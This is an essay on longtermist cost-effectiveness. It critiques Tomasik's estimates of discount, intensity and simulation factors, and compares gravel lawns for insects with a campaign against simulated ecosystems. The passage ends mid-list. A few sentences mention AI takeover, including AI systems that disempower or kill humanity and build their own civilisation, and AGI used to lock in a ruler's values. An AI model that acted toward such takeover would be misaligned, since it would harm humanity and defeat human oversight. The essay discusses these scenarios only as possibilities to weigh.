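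Rulers have lost control of the future mainly because they die, cannot choose their successors' values, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. MacAskill argues that AGI could remove all three limits. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the army and police, and store copies of it in many places. That power could later reload the original AGI to check that newer systems' goals had not drifted. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design later generations to share their values. If planets and stars are much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that settle them first could keep them.

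Control that starts out temporary can become lasting. In MacAskill's example, a world government that can stay in power for 10 years uses that time to secure another 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Because each period is twice as long as the last, 30 periods add up to more than 10 billion years. If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in each period (our assumption), it would have a 4% chance of lasting that long. By contrast, a government with a 1% chance of falling every year would almost certainly be gone within 1,000 years.

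MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is not an estimate of D, but if people alive now settle a third of the uncertainty, the factor for later generations may be closer to a third than to Tomasik's 0.01. D would then be about 0.03 and the L/S ratio about 3 × 10^8.

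That reading assumes an ordinary donor can affect what gets settled. A lasting world government would preserve the influence of the people who shaped it, and a donor may not be one of them. Also, if the decisive events happen in 300 years, several generations could override her before anything becomes permanent.

She also needs to know which outcomes are better. MacAskill requires an effect to last and to change the expected value of the future predictably. He argues that we can sometimes predict whether a change will be good or bad, since people who seize absolute power, for example, are more likely than average to be cruel. A donor who works against dictatorship might therefore be more than 53% confident of doing good. For campaigns whose long-term effects are harder to trace, his arguments about persistence leave Tomasik's 0.1 unchanged.

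### Preventing extinction and changing values

Tomasik notes that people who want to prevent human extinction may not need to discount as much as he does. A change in values can drift away while civilisation continues, but a civilisation that avoids extinction does not have to keep any particular values for the effect to last. (Preventing extinction is not one of his own priorities.)

Extinction still needs some discount, because another civilisation might replace ours. MacAskill thinks there is a better than even chance that, if humans but not most other mammals died out, another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at about 50%. If we take both chances as one half, the chance that our region would stay empty is 25%. If a replacement civilisation would be as good as ours, this reduces the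 value of preventing extinction by about 75%. If we keep Tomasik's 0.1 for doubt about direction, D is 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025, which is 25 times his figure.

The direction here includes whether a surviving civilisation would do more good than harm. Someone who is only 53% confident that it would still has to apply the factor of 0.1 to work on preventing extinction. The milder discount doesn't automatically apply to preventing an AI takeover either. Forethought's essay points out that AI systems which disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks such a takeover would be a great loss has to judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than ours, which is a judgement about quality like those involved in changing values.

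Later risks of extinction also limit how much good a donor does by preventing extinction now. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler, 2018) works through an argument for this by the philosopher Toby Ord. If the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, humanity can expect to last 99 more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to 100. If the risk is 50% in every century, removing this century's risk raises the expected duration from one century to two. The gain is one century in both cases because a higher risk means there is more to remove this century but also a shorter expected future afterwards.

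Eliminating this century's extinction risk does more good if the risk will be lower in later centuries. In an example from Sittler, the risk is 10% a century for 1,000 years and 0.1% a century after that. Eliminating this century's risk then adds about 39 centuries to humanity's expected future. Many people who want to prevent extinction believe the risk follows a pattern like this, and call the present a "time of perils". The philosopher David Thorstad has argued against that hypothesis.

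Sittler explains that the dispute depends on where the risk comes from. If a few causes, such as great wars and pandemics, account for most of it, surviving for a very long time would be strong evidence that we had dealt with them, so the risk should fall. But if new technologies keep bringing new dangers, the risk may never fall. Even a constant risk of one in a million per century would leave only about a 0.005% chance of surviving for a billion years. Spreading to other stars would protect humanity from local disasters, but not from dangers that could travel between settlements.

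All of this affects N because it determines how much experience the far future contains. A donor who prevents extinction can therefore use a milder discount D than one who changes values, but neither can assume a very large N if the risk stays high.

### Estimating D from what money can buy

Tarsney's figures also allow a more direct estimate of D for preventing extinction, though he does not make one. D is the share of far-future experience that a donation affects, divided by the share of near-term experience that the same money could affect. In 2019 he valued present human life at 6 billion healthy years per year, or 6 × 10^11 over a century. The health programmes add 10,000 healthy years, which is 1.7 × 10^-8 of that total. The research raises the chance of having a far future by 2 × 10^-14. D is therefore about 1.2 × 10^-6, close to the figure in Tomasik's comment.

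*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* also derives values of p from other estimates. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's work on biosecurity implies a p between 6.4 × 10^-14 and 8 × 10^-10 for each $1 million. Benjamin Todd's estimate for reducing extinction risk in general implies about 10^-7. The last two columns use the values of T and F from Tomasik's essay and from his comment.

| Source of p | D | L/S, essay's T and F | L/S, comment's T and F |
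|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's lower bound | 1.2 × 10^-6 | 1.2 × 10^4 | 1.2 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, low | 3.8 × 10^-6 | 3.8 × 10^4 | 3.8 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, high | 0.05 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^4 |
| Todd | 6 | 6 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^6 |

These figures depend on the assumption that survival is good, and allowing for replacement civilisations would divide them by about four. The D of 6 means $1 million would affect a larger share of the far future than of the next century. This is possible in principle, but it contradicts the usual assumption that the far future is harder to influence.

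D also depends on the benchmark. Tarsney concedes that helping animals may achieve much more per dollar than health programmes do. If a farm-animal charity affects 100 times as large a share of near-term experience, every D in the table falls by a factor of 100. The values in the table still span a factor of five million, far more than the gap between Tomasik's two figures.

### Caring less about later welfare

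Tomasik and Tarsney give equal weight to welfare regardless of when it occurs. Some people think it is acceptable to care less about welfare the later it comes, even if we are certain to affect it. The following calculation is our own.

Suppose a donor discounts welfare by 1% per year. Welfare 1,000 years from now then has a weight of 1/1.01^1000, or about 5 × 10^-5. She would rather spare one person from pain today than spare 20,000 people from the same pain in 1,000 years, and many philosophers reject discounting welfare for this reason. Suppose also that the simulated Earths and the benefits of far-future work both lie 1,000 years after the real present. With the essay's figures and an N of 10^30, there are 10^24 simulated Earths.

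Consider a donor on the real Earth who uses EDT or FDT and counts dates from her own present:

1. Far-future work was worth 10^31. It is now worth about 5 × 10^26.
2. Near-term help on the real Earth is worth 1. On the simulated Earths it was worth 10^24, and is now worth about 5 × 10^19.
3. The ratio is still 10^7, because the same factor reduces the far-future benefits and nearly all of the near-term ones.

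For a donor who uses CDT and counts dates from her own present, the ratio of far-future to near-term value falls from 10^7 to about 480. Near-term help comes soon for her whether her Earth is real or simulated, so it is worth 1. Far-future work is worth 10^31 × 4.8 × 10^-5 if she is on the real Earth, which has probability 10^-24, so its expected value is about 480.

The theories disagree here only because the two donors use different clocks for the simulations. The EDT donor dates simulated events by the real calendar, on which they are 1,000 years away. The CDT donor dates them from wherever she may be. If both use the same rule, they agree:

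| | Everyone uses the real Earth's calendar | Each donor's help is dated from her own present |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 10^7 | 480 |
| EDT or FDT | 10^7 | 480 |

People who care less about later welfare usually measure "later" from *their own* present, which favours the second column for CDT. Under EDT and FDT, that attitude gives the copies different goals, because the real donor cares very little about help on simulated Earths, while a simulated donor cares about it fully. If each donor measures all delays from her own present, the ratio is 10^7 for both, since the simulations and the far-future benefits occur at the same time. It falls to 480 only if a donor values what each copy does from that copy's point of view.

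For the factor to cancel, the simulations and the far-future benefits must also have similar dates. If the benefits came 1,000 years after the simulations, the ratio would be 480 even on the real calendar. If simulators devoted the same share of experience to full-Earth simulations in every future year, the factor would cancel year by year.

There must also be enough simulated Earths to outweigh the real one after discounting. At 1% a year, 10^24 simulated Earths count for less than one real Earth once they are more than about 5,550 years away. If they and the far-future benefits were 10,000 years away, far-future work would be worth about 6 × 10^-13 to a donor on the real Earth, compared with 1 for near-term help. She would choose near-term help for the sake of her own Earth, and her simulated copies would not affect her choice.

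## Choosing the weight for intensity of experience

With Tomasik's 2016 figures, D makes far-future work 1,000 times less valuable relative to near-term help, and T makes it 10,000 times more valuable. If T were 1, his L/S ratio would be 10^3 instead of 10^7. In his LessWrong comment, T is 100 and the interventions tie, so lowering T to 1 would make near-term help 100 times as valuable as far-future work.

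### What T measures

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik calculates the value of an emotion by multiplying the being's sentience by the emotion's intensity and duration. If a fly has a hundredth of a human's sentience and spends a tenth of a year in a state ten times as intense as a fly's usual emotions, the value is 0.01 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.01. This is the same as for a human who spends a hundredth of a year in an emotion of ordinary intensity.

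N and F measure only sentience and duration, so T must account for intensity. T would be high if many future beings valued intense feelings for their own sake. It would be closer to 1 if much far-future experience belonged to minor subroutines of larger programs, because such subroutines may feel very little.

Tomasik's definition of intensity works poorly for designed minds. He compares an emotion with those typical for the being, given its evolution and physiology. A program designed to be permanently ecstatic has no evolutionary history, and ecstasy is typical for it, so by this definition its ecstasy has an intensity of 1. When he estimates T, he instead compares future feelings with average experiences on Earth. That avoids the problem but requires some way to compare the feelings of very different minds.

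T also covers how much control we have over what a being feels. Programmers could decide what a digital being feels, whereas people tend to get used to improvements in their lives. Tomasik notes that this advantage is smaller for someone who reduces suffering by reducing populations, because preventing an animal, biological or digital, from existing prevents all of its suffering.

A donor can only weakly influence the future programmers who will control digital minds. D already accounts for this, so T should include only how much better a digital being's life becomes once her influence reaches it. Tomasik's estimate of T is based only on intensity of experience, so it does not count her weak influence a second time.

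### How a rare extreme determines the average

Tomasik supposes that an expected 0.01% of far-future experience is 10^8 times as intense as average experience on Earth. If the rest is as intense as the Earth average, the mean intensity is 0.0001 × 10^8 + 0.9999 × 1, or about 10^4 times that average. The median is 1, because 99.99% of far-future experience has that intensity.

The next table varies his two inputs and keeps his values for D and F.

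| Share that is extremely intense | Intensity of that share | T | L/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 10^8 | 10^4 | 10^7 |
| 10^-6 | 10^8 | about 100 | 10^5 |
| 10^-8 | 10^8 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 10^-4 | 10^4 | 2 | 2,000 |
| none | – | 1 | 1,000 |

Tomasik doesn't derive either input. If the most intense experiences are only 10,000 times as intense as ours, they merely double T.

An average is the right summary for someone who maximises expected value, provided that her work affects the extreme experiences. In Tomasik's estimate, those experiences account for 99.99% of the far future's weighted value. Work that affected only the other experiences would have a T of about 1. This may be true of his example of a campaign against detailed simulations of ecosystems. Simulated insects presumably feel about as intensely as real ones, so L/S for that campaign would be closer to 1,000 than to 10^7. A donor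 who tries to prevent the most extreme suffering could use the full T of 10^4.

### Could digital minds feel so much more than we do?

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) lists ways minds running on computers could gain far more welfare than humans do from the same resources. Two of these ways concern the strength of feelings.

Engineers could remove the limits that evolution placed on pleasure. Hunger regulates our enjoyment of food, and boredom and tolerance weaken most repeated pleasures. A digital mind without these limits could have intense pleasures all the time. This would raise the average intensity of its experience, but only up to that of the most intense pleasure a human can feel. If that were 100 times as intense as an ordinary experience (an invented figure), removing these limits could not raise T above 100.

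Shulman and Bostrom also raise what they call a more speculative possibility, that digital minds could have feelings outside the human range. They argue that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while no single meal or sexual act affects its reproduction nearly as much per second. Engineers could design pleasures as intense as the worst torments.

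This argument from evolution is weaker for a donor like Tomasik, who mainly wants to reduce suffering, because it gives a reason to expect pleasure to catch up with pain but no reason to expect pain to become 10^8 times worse. Shulman and Bostrom say that misery far beyond human experience might be possible, but the argument doesn't support that claim.

Intensity may also have a ceiling, since a feeling that takes up all of a mind's attention and overrides every other concern might be as intense as a feeling can be. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a larger, "more conscious" mind could contain a greater amount of maximally intense experience. In Tomasik's terms, however, a larger mind has more *sentience*, so the extra amount should be counted in N.

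The same is true of several other items on their list. Computer hardware switches millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Tomasik counts years as the being experiences them, so N already includes this speed, and raising T as well would count it twice. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the paper does not separate individuals who benefit more than a human does from groups that benefit more because they are numerous. A donor who takes T from the paper should leave out the advantages that come from being numerous.

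It is also disputed whether felt time is the right measure of duration. Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* considers the possibility that digital people will experience far more subjective time than we do in the same period. If only clock time matters, fast minds are worth less. But simulated Earths would probably run fast too. If the correction divided both kinds of experience by 1,000, N would fall and F would stay the same, so L/S would barely change as long as there were still many simulated Earths.

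Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that human-sized minds are the most efficient way to produce welfare. Much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people appear to be as aware as sighted people. Designers of minds could leave such parts out, but an accurate simulation of Earth has to include them. The same amount of computing might therefore produce less experience in a simulated Earth than in a designed mind. That would lower F, because F is a share of experience.

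There are good reasons to doubt a figure as high as 10^8. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human lives, but not hard to imagine a very large population. The figure may not even have a clear meaning if welfare consists in satisfying preferences. In standard utility theory, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 1,000 changes none of its choices. The strength of a preference is defined only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so comparing agents requires an additional rule. Giving every agent equal weight would exclude extremely strong preferences, but it might also count a thermostat as much as a person.

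More recent work has not settled these questions. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether two equally intense pains could differ in how conscious they are. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises the possibility that digital minds will have strong desires but few conscious experiences. If so, T would depend heavily on whether desires matter in themselves.

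### The two-envelopes problem

Suppose a donor thinks a unit of far-future experience is equally likely to be worth T = 100 or T = 0.01 units of present experience. On average, it is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 0.01, or about 50, units of present experience. But a unit of present experience is then equally likely to be worth 0.01 or 100 units of far-future experience, which also averages about 50. Whichever kind of experience she uses as her standard, the other seems about 50 times as valuable.

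| | L/S, present experience as unit | L/S, far-future experience as unit |
|---|---|---|
| Essay's D and F | 50,000 | 20 |
| D equal to F | 50 | 0.02 |
| Comment's D and F | 0.5 | 0.0002 |

Changing the unit changes L/S by a factor of about 2,500, and in the middle row it reverses the ranking.

This resembles a puzzle about money. One of two envelopes holds twice as much as the other. You pick one and call the amount inside it C. The other is equally likely to hold ½C or 2C, which averages 1.25C, so it seems you should switch. But after switching, you could use the same argument to justify switching back. The mistake is that C stands for different amounts in the two cases. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, you are equally likely to gain or lose $10 by switching.

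Tomasik applied the puzzle to animals in *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, on the site Reducing Suffering. You can spare either one human or two elephants from pain, and an elephant is equally likely to count as much as a human or a quarter as much. (He based the quarter on an outdated neuron count.) If the human counts as 1, the elephants' expected value is ½ × 2 + ½ × ½ = 1.25, but if the two elephants together count as 1, the human's expected value is also 1.25.

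He argues that the problem can be solved if the uncertainty is about facts. Suppose you measure pleasure by the activity of particular neurons, and you know the figure for a human but have not yet studied elephants. The human's value is then fixed at 1, and you can correctly say that the two elephants are worth 1.25 on average.

Moral uncertainty about whether brain size matters in itself is harder to handle, because you are averaging two moral views, and each determines only how the animals compare with one another. Multiplying all of one view's values by 1,000 leaves its recommendations unchanged, but doing this to the view that favours the human changes the averages to 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants. Tomasik thinks no scale is correct and advises against averaging over moral views in this way.

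His advice also applies to his own estimate of T. The estimate is sound if we have an agreed measure of intensity and expect 0.01% of far-future experience to reach 10^8 on that measure. Suppose instead that a donor has a 0.01% credence in a *moral view* that gives far-future experience 10^8 times the weight of present experience, and otherwise believes that the two have equal weight. With present experience as the unit, T is still about 10^4. With far-future experience as the unit, present experience has an expected weight of almost exactly 1, so T is about 1 and L/S falls from 10^7 to 1,000.

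### Fixing the unit

The most developed solution is to use human experience as the unit, which Michael St. Jules defends in *Solution to the Two Envelopes Problem for Moral Weights*. He argues that we know how bad our own suffering is by experiencing it. If scientists discovered that humans have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion, nobody's headache would matter less. Theories of consciousness are attempts to explain these experiences, so a change of theory should change our estimates for other beings but not the value we assign to our own experiences.

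St. Jules adds that non-human units can fail completely. Suppose a chicken has a 50% chance of mattering 1% as much as a human and otherwise doesn't matter at all. The chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average if the human is the unit, but if the chicken is the unit, the human's average value is infinite or undefined, because the calculation divides by zero in the case where the chicken doesn't matter. Far-future experience has the same problem as a unit, because digital minds may also feel nothing.

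*The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* uses a similar argument to defend a project by the research group Rethink Priorities, which estimated how much various farmed animals can suffer or flourish. The project assumed that only pleasure and pain matter and treated brains and behaviour as evidence of them, so its uncertainty was mostly factual. The post warns against simply extending the project's method to non-biological systems, because behaviour that suggests pain in an animal related to us may be much weaker evidence of pain in a program.

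Commenters on the post objected that the solution treats symmetrical cases unequally. Suppose a human and an alien can rescue only one of two companions, one human and one alien. The human thinks there is a 50% chance that aliens have as many neurons as humans, a 25% chance that they have a tenth as many and a 25% chance that they have ten times as many. If value is proportional to neurons, she expects an alien to be worth 3.025 humans. The alien makes the same calculation about humans, so each wants to save the other's companion.

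Defenders replied that the two have different evidence, since each has felt only its own kind of pain. That would be a good answer if you could tell from feeling a pain where it falls on a scale that covers all minds. One critic pointed out that you would then need prior beliefs about how bad experiences can be, and have to ask whether your own turned out better or worse than you expected, which he had never seen anyone try.

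For T, fixing the human unit gives an average of 50 in our example, which favours the far future. In general, this solution favours the minds we understand least, because high possible values raise the average more than low ones reduce it.

If two moral views value some things for the same reasons, those things can also serve as a common unit. For example, two donors might agree about toothache and disagree only about feelings beyond the human range. If toothache is the unit, even a small credence in the view that gives extreme feelings enormous weight can produce a high T.

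Tomasik prefers a "moral parliament", in which each view gets influence in proportion to its credibility and the views bargain over resources. A donor split evenly between a T of 100 and a T of 0.01 might give half her money to each charity, without calculating an average. Tomasik rejects rescaling each view so that its best possible outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0. This rescaling makes you indifferent between the human and the elephants, but it could also favour selfishness if you are unsure whether only your own welfare matters, because you can move your own life toward its best possible state much more easily than you can do the same for all animals.

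### The weight of simulated beings

If there are many simulated Earths, nearly all the beings that near-term help reaches are digital too, so donors should also question the weight they give to these beings' experiences. If all digital experience were more intense than biological experience, or less intense, the difference would almost cancel out, as doubts about whether any digital mind is conscious did earlier. T affects the ranking only because the intensity of experience may differ between designed minds and simulated people and animals.

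A donor should make a deduction for crude simulations only if she began by counting simulations instead of experience. Tomasik counts a copy as a third of a copy if everyone in its simulation has a third of the normal sentience. Suppose that N is 10^30 and simulators run 3 × 10^24 Earths with that level of sentience. Together they contain 10^24 Earths' worth of experience, so F is 10^-6 and near-term help is worth 10^24. This F already includes the deduction, so if the donor divided by three again, her L/S ratio would be three times too high.

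Another proposal gives less moral weight to beings that take a longer description to locate. A short description might pick out a person on the original Earth by her place in the order of births. A description of her simulated copy would also have to specify the computer and the simulation. Near-term help would therefore lose much of the value it has in simulations. But most other beings in a vast future would be hard to locate too, and Tomasik considers it unclear whether near-term or far-future help would lose more.

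### Do duplicates count?

A donor might accept that simulated people matter and still deny that a thousand identical experiences matter more than one. Tomasik imagines 1,000 simulations containing identical copies of you and of the people you help. If duplicates add nothing, near-term help is worth a thousandth as much. If everything in the far future is also repeated about 1,000 times, the value of far-future work shrinks by the same factor, and the ratio between the two stays the same. But future civilisations might deliberately make each mind different, in which case far-future work would keep its value.

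With the essay's figures and N = 10^30, an evidential or functional decision theorist values near-term help at 10^24 and far-future work at 10^31. If all the Earths are identical and together count only once, while the rest of the future is varied, near-term help is worth only 1. The ratio of far-future to near-term value, L/S, then rises from 10^7 to 10^31, the same as if there were no simulations.

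CDT gives a different ratio, even though the copies are perfect and F is known. A causal decision theorist still values far-future work at 10^7, because she is probably simulated. If she expects her copies to help in the near term, her own near-term help is worth 1, because it would remove the only remaining instance of the suffering, and her ratio is 10^7. If she expects them not to help, her near-term help is worth nothing, because the same suffering continues elsewhere, and her ratio is infinite.

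In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have one experience between them or two, and argues that they have two. Knowing all the physical facts is not enough to answer this, since we also have to decide how experiences correspond to physical systems. Tomasik quotes Bostrom's argument that in an infinite universe, every possible human brain state would almost certainly exist somewhere whatever we did. If duplicate brain states added no experience, we could never cause any pain or pleasure, and there would be no point in trying to prevent suffering.

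A mailing-list reply to Bostrom called his argument "wishful thinking". It argued that ethics still makes sense even if all experiences occur, because some are rarer than others. This is a fair objection to inferring how many experiences there are from what ethics requires, but it doesn't support ignoring duplicates. If it matters how common an experience is, sparing animals pain on 10^24 Earths matters more than doing so on one.

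Counting experiences may also be harder than counting brains. Bostrom argues in *Quantity of experience* that a computer with unreliable parts, or one that does some of its work in parallel, could produce a fractional number of identical experiences. The number of simulated Earths might then depend on details of the hardware. *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* starts from the intuition that duplicating a mind gives exactly two minds. It argues that functionalism, which identifies minds by how their states interact, wrongly implies that the pair contains a third. Both difficulties also apply to other digital minds in the far future.

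Most simulations may not be exact duplicates, since Tomasik expects them to differ in small details that leave donors' choices unchanged. He sees little reason for simulators to repeat a history exactly, except to check for errors or replicate a result. If simulators ran each distinct history 1,000 times, 10^24 simulations would include 10^21 distinct histories, and L/S would rise only from 10^7 to 10^10.

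Tomasik objects to the possible reply that near-duplicates also count for little, because it would then be less bad for identical twins with similar lives to die the same horrible death than for two very different people to die equally horribly. He also doubts that there is a fact about what counts as a duplicate. For example, the same program on two laptops has the same logic but runs on different matter in different places.

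A donor who is unsure whether duplicates count faces the two-envelopes problem again. Suppose she gives each view a credence of one half. If an experience that occurs only once has the same value under both views, near-term help is worth about 5 × 10^23 on average and far-future work 10^31, so L/S is about 2 × 10^7. She could instead scale the views so that the total value of helping on all the Earths is the same under both. Far-future work would then be worth 10^55 under the view that duplicates don't count, and L/S would be about 5 × 10^30.

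The first scale seems better justified, because a single instance of suffering is bad for the same reason on both views. On that scale, a 50% credence that duplicates count preserves half of the value that simulated copies add to near-term help.

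## A full comparison of two interventions, with its likely errors

Tomasik's example of near-term help is converting lawns to gravel, which is meant to reduce insect suffering on Earth in the coming decades. His example of far-future work is spreading the view that it is wrong to run detailed simulations of ecosystems, which is meant to reduce insect suffering inside computers. This section works through the full calculation for both, then adjusts it for side effects and for how simulators might respond.

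### What a gravel lawn achieves

The near-term figures come from Reducing Suffering's *Convert grass lawns to gravel to reduce insect suffering*. Tomasik thinks most insects die soon after birth and probably suffer more than they enjoy, so he counts a smaller insect population as a benefit. Gravel stops plants from growing, which leaves insects less to eat.

He guesses that grass supports five insects per square foot, or about 44,000 on an average American lawn. He adds the same number for bacteria, nematodes and similar organisms, for a total of 88,000 "effective insects". If they go through one generation a year and the gravel lasts 20 years, the gravel would prevent about 1.8 million short lives. At a cost of $10,000, that is about 180 per dollar.

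Grass also stores carbon, and Tomasik thinks climate change is slightly more likely to increase insect numbers than to reduce them. For a lawn that nobody maintains, he calculates that the lost carbon storage could add 79,000 effective insects a year, which would cancel most of the benefit. He says he adjusted his inputs to bring the two figures close together, to show how uncertain the answer is. Mowing and fertiliser also cause emissions, so gravel is more likely to do good if it replaces a managed lawn, which we assume from here on.

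Tomasik warns that the similar estimates in the table in Reducing Suffering's *Cost-Effectiveness Comparison for Different Ways to Reduce Insect Suffering* could be wrong by a few orders of magnitude, and that it is not always clear whether an intervention does good or harm.

### Three sets of figures

The next table uses L/S = TD/(1/N + F) with N = 10^30, so 1/N is too small to matter.

| | T | D | F | L/S |
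|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring near-term help | 1 | 10^-6 | 10^-4 | 0.01 |
| Central | 1 | 10^-3 | 10^-6 | 1,000 |
| Favouring the far future | 10^4 | 10^-2 | 10^-10 | 10^12 |

The central row contains Tomasik's 2016 values for D and F. T is 1 in that row because simulated insects probably feel no more intensely than real ones. D and F in the first row come from his LessWrong comment. The last row is based on the assumptions that the campaign makes people care about all digital minds, that its influence is more likely to last, and that simulators run relatively few Earths.

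The interventions tie when T × D = F. The next table changes one central value at a time:

| | Central value | Near-term help is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| F | 10^-6 | above 10^-3 |
| D | 10^-3 | below 10^-6 |
| T | 1 | below 10^-3 |

To change the ranking, one of the three quantities would have to be wrong by a factor of 1,000, or all three by a factor of ten in the same direction. Errors that large are quite possible.

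D is easier to interpret in terms of money. The world has roughly 10^18 insects, so spending $10,000 to remove 44,000 of them for 20 years prevents about 10^-14 of the next century's insect life. If insects stand in for all near-term experience, a D of 10^-3 means that spending the same amount on the campaign would prevent about 10^-17 of far-future suffering. At the break-even D of 10^-6, it would prevent 10^-20. We know of no evidence that a donor could use to judge which figure is closer to the truth.

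D also depends on how good the near-term option is. Tomasik supposes that advertising could persuade one more person to switch to gravel for $900, which would prevent about 1,000 effective-insect-years per dollar. Spending $10,000 to convert your own lawn to gravel prevents about 90 per dollar. If D is 10^-3 compared with converting your own lawn, it is about 9 × 10^-5 compared with the advertising, and the central ratio falls from 1,000 to about 90.

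### The campaign's narrow target

The central row is still too generous to the campaign. The formula credits far-future work with influence over all far-future experience, but a campaign against simulating ecosystems affects only simulated ecosystems. The reasons Tomasik gives for his D are doubt about direction and the influence of later generations, and neither allows for this. We should therefore multiply D by the share of far-future experience that simulated ecosystems contain. (Gravel needs no such correction if wild animals have most of the experience on Earth.)

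| Share of far-future experience in simulated ecosystems | D | L/S |
|---|---|---|
| all of it | 10^-3 | 1,000 |
| 10^-2 | 10^-5 | 10 |
| 10^-3 | 10^-6 | 1 |
| 10^-4 | 10^-7 | 0.1 |
| 10^-6 | 10^-9 | 0.001 |

Tomasik guessed that ancestor simulations of every kind would account for 10^-4 of far-future experience. If nobody simulated any other ecosystems, near-term help would be ten times better using his own values for D and F. In the last row, the only simulated ecosystems are in full-Earth simulations of our period, so both interventions target the same insects. Laying gravel then does more good because the donor's copies in those simulations can lay it too, while the campaign has to work across a long and uncertain future.

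The campaign's supporters could reply that it would change more than ecosystems, because a person who comes to believe that simulated insects matter may also object to other programs that suffer. This is plausible, and probably the main reason to fund such a campaign. But then L/S depends more on how far the concern spreads than on the campaign's stated goal.

### Side effects of near-term help

So far we have assumed that gravel has no effect on the far future. Tomasik argues against such assumptions in an essay on why charities rarely differ astronomically in cost-effectiveness. In one example, charity A achieves 1,000 units of good per dollar by its main measure and charity B achieves 1. Their side effects add 30 units to A and 6 to B, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to 147.

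Some side effects occur because people move between causes. He reasons that if 5% of the people you recruit to one cause later move to a better one, recruiting for the first should be about 5% as good as recruiting for the second. Someone who learns about insect suffering from a neighbour's gravel might later campaign for simulated insects.

Let q be the near-term act's effect on the far future as a fraction of the campaign's effect. The near-term act is then worth S + qL in total, and the campaign is better by a factor of

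**L/(S + qL) = (L/S)/(1 + q × L/S)**

When q is positive, this cannot exceed 1/q. If q is 0.01, the campaign is at most 100 times better, however large the far future is.

| | q = 0 | q = 0.01 | q = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring near-term help | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Central | 1,000 | 91 | −111 |
| Favouring the far future | 10^12 | 100 | −100 |

The last column matters because side effects can be harmful. A ratio of −111 means that gravel does net harm and the campaign does 111 times as much good as gravel does harm. Tomasik said in a later comment on his essay that people sometimes forget this, and that his claim is only about the size of charities' total effects, not whether they are good or bad. He also worries that buying land in order to cover it could anger people and damage the movement to spread concern for wild animals.

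The limit of 1/q therefore makes near-term help look better only if we have reason to think q is positive. When L/S is above 100, a q of −0.01 is enough to make gravel harmful overall. A donor who accepts the central figures should care more about what her lawn leads people to think than about the insects on it.

### Fewer animals may mean more simulations

Simulators might respond to what we do. If they model every animal's neurons, a simulation with fewer animals takes less compute, and they could use the spare compute to run more simulations.

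In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik works through an extreme case in which nearly all the computing goes to minds and simulators always use up a fixed budget. Each simulation begins with 10,000 units of animal experience and one unit of human experience. People then eliminate 90% of the animals, which leaves 1,000 units of animal experience per simulation. Simulators can now run 9.991 times as many simulations, so total animal experience falls by only 0.09%, from 10,000 units to 9,991 for each original simulation.

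For the benefit to disappear like this, two things must be true. The first is that animals use most of the computing. An accurate simulation also has to model weather, groundwater and soil chemistry, which exist with or without insects. Tomasik suggests that such processes might use 99% of the computing. Halving the amount of life would then reduce the computing needed by only 1% × 50% = 0.5%. Simulators could run about 0.5% more Earths, and total animal suffering would still fall by nearly half. To cancel the benefit, they would have to use the freed computing for programs with about 100 times as much suffering per operation as a typical Earth simulation.

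Simulators also have to spend the savings on something just as bad. Suppose animals do use all the computing, and a 10% fall in cost leads simulators to run 5% more Earths. Total suffering is then 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 of what it was. Scientists who need a fixed number of runs might not run any more. If simulators spend the savings on other programs, a T above 1 does not show that those programs are worse, because T measures intensity per unit of experience and many programs may contain hardly any experience.

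A donor who was certain that gravel's benefit disappeared in every simulation would count only its benefit on the real Earth. With the central figures, S would fall from 10^24 to 1 and L/S would rise to 10^27. But a 90% chance that the benefit disappears reduces S only tenfold, which raises L/S from 1,000 to 10,000. More humane slaughter largely avoids the problem, because it hardly changes how much computation a simulation needs.

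Tomasik also mentions the opposite strategy of increasing the computing power needed to simulate our world without adding minds, for instance by monitoring rocks deep underground. That could backfire if simulators respond by ending the simulation. Greene argues that we should include this risk when calculating the expected value of experiments that test whether we are simulated, and the same reasoning seems to apply to this strategy.

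### Watching the insects

A careful donor might want to count the insects on lawns before and after the change. But Tomasik worries that simulators model wildlife in more detail when someone is watching. In his example, monitoring that reduces suffering by 10% has an expected benefit of 50% × 10% = 5% of the normal amount of suffering, while the expected harm from a 5% chance of triggering more detail is 5% × 90% = 4.5%.

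The margin is so small that the answer changes once the chance of triggering more detail exceeds about 5.6%. If monitoring let people reduce suffering by 20% instead, the benefit would be 10% and the harm 4%. The worry is therefore most serious for monitoring that is unlikely to lead to any action. A donor could also avoid some of the risk by measuring plant growth rather than counting insects.

### Could simulated people influence base reality?

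The calculation assumes that far-future work achieves nothing in a simulation that ends soon. Yet many simulations may exist for research, so simulated people might affect base reality through what their simulators learn from them. Tomasik considers this a weak argument and gives four replies:

- Simulators who wanted general knowledge would do better to ask advanced AI systems than to simulate a planet of primates, few of whom do science.
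- If we help merely by showing how a civilisation develops, we have no reason to act in one way instead of another.
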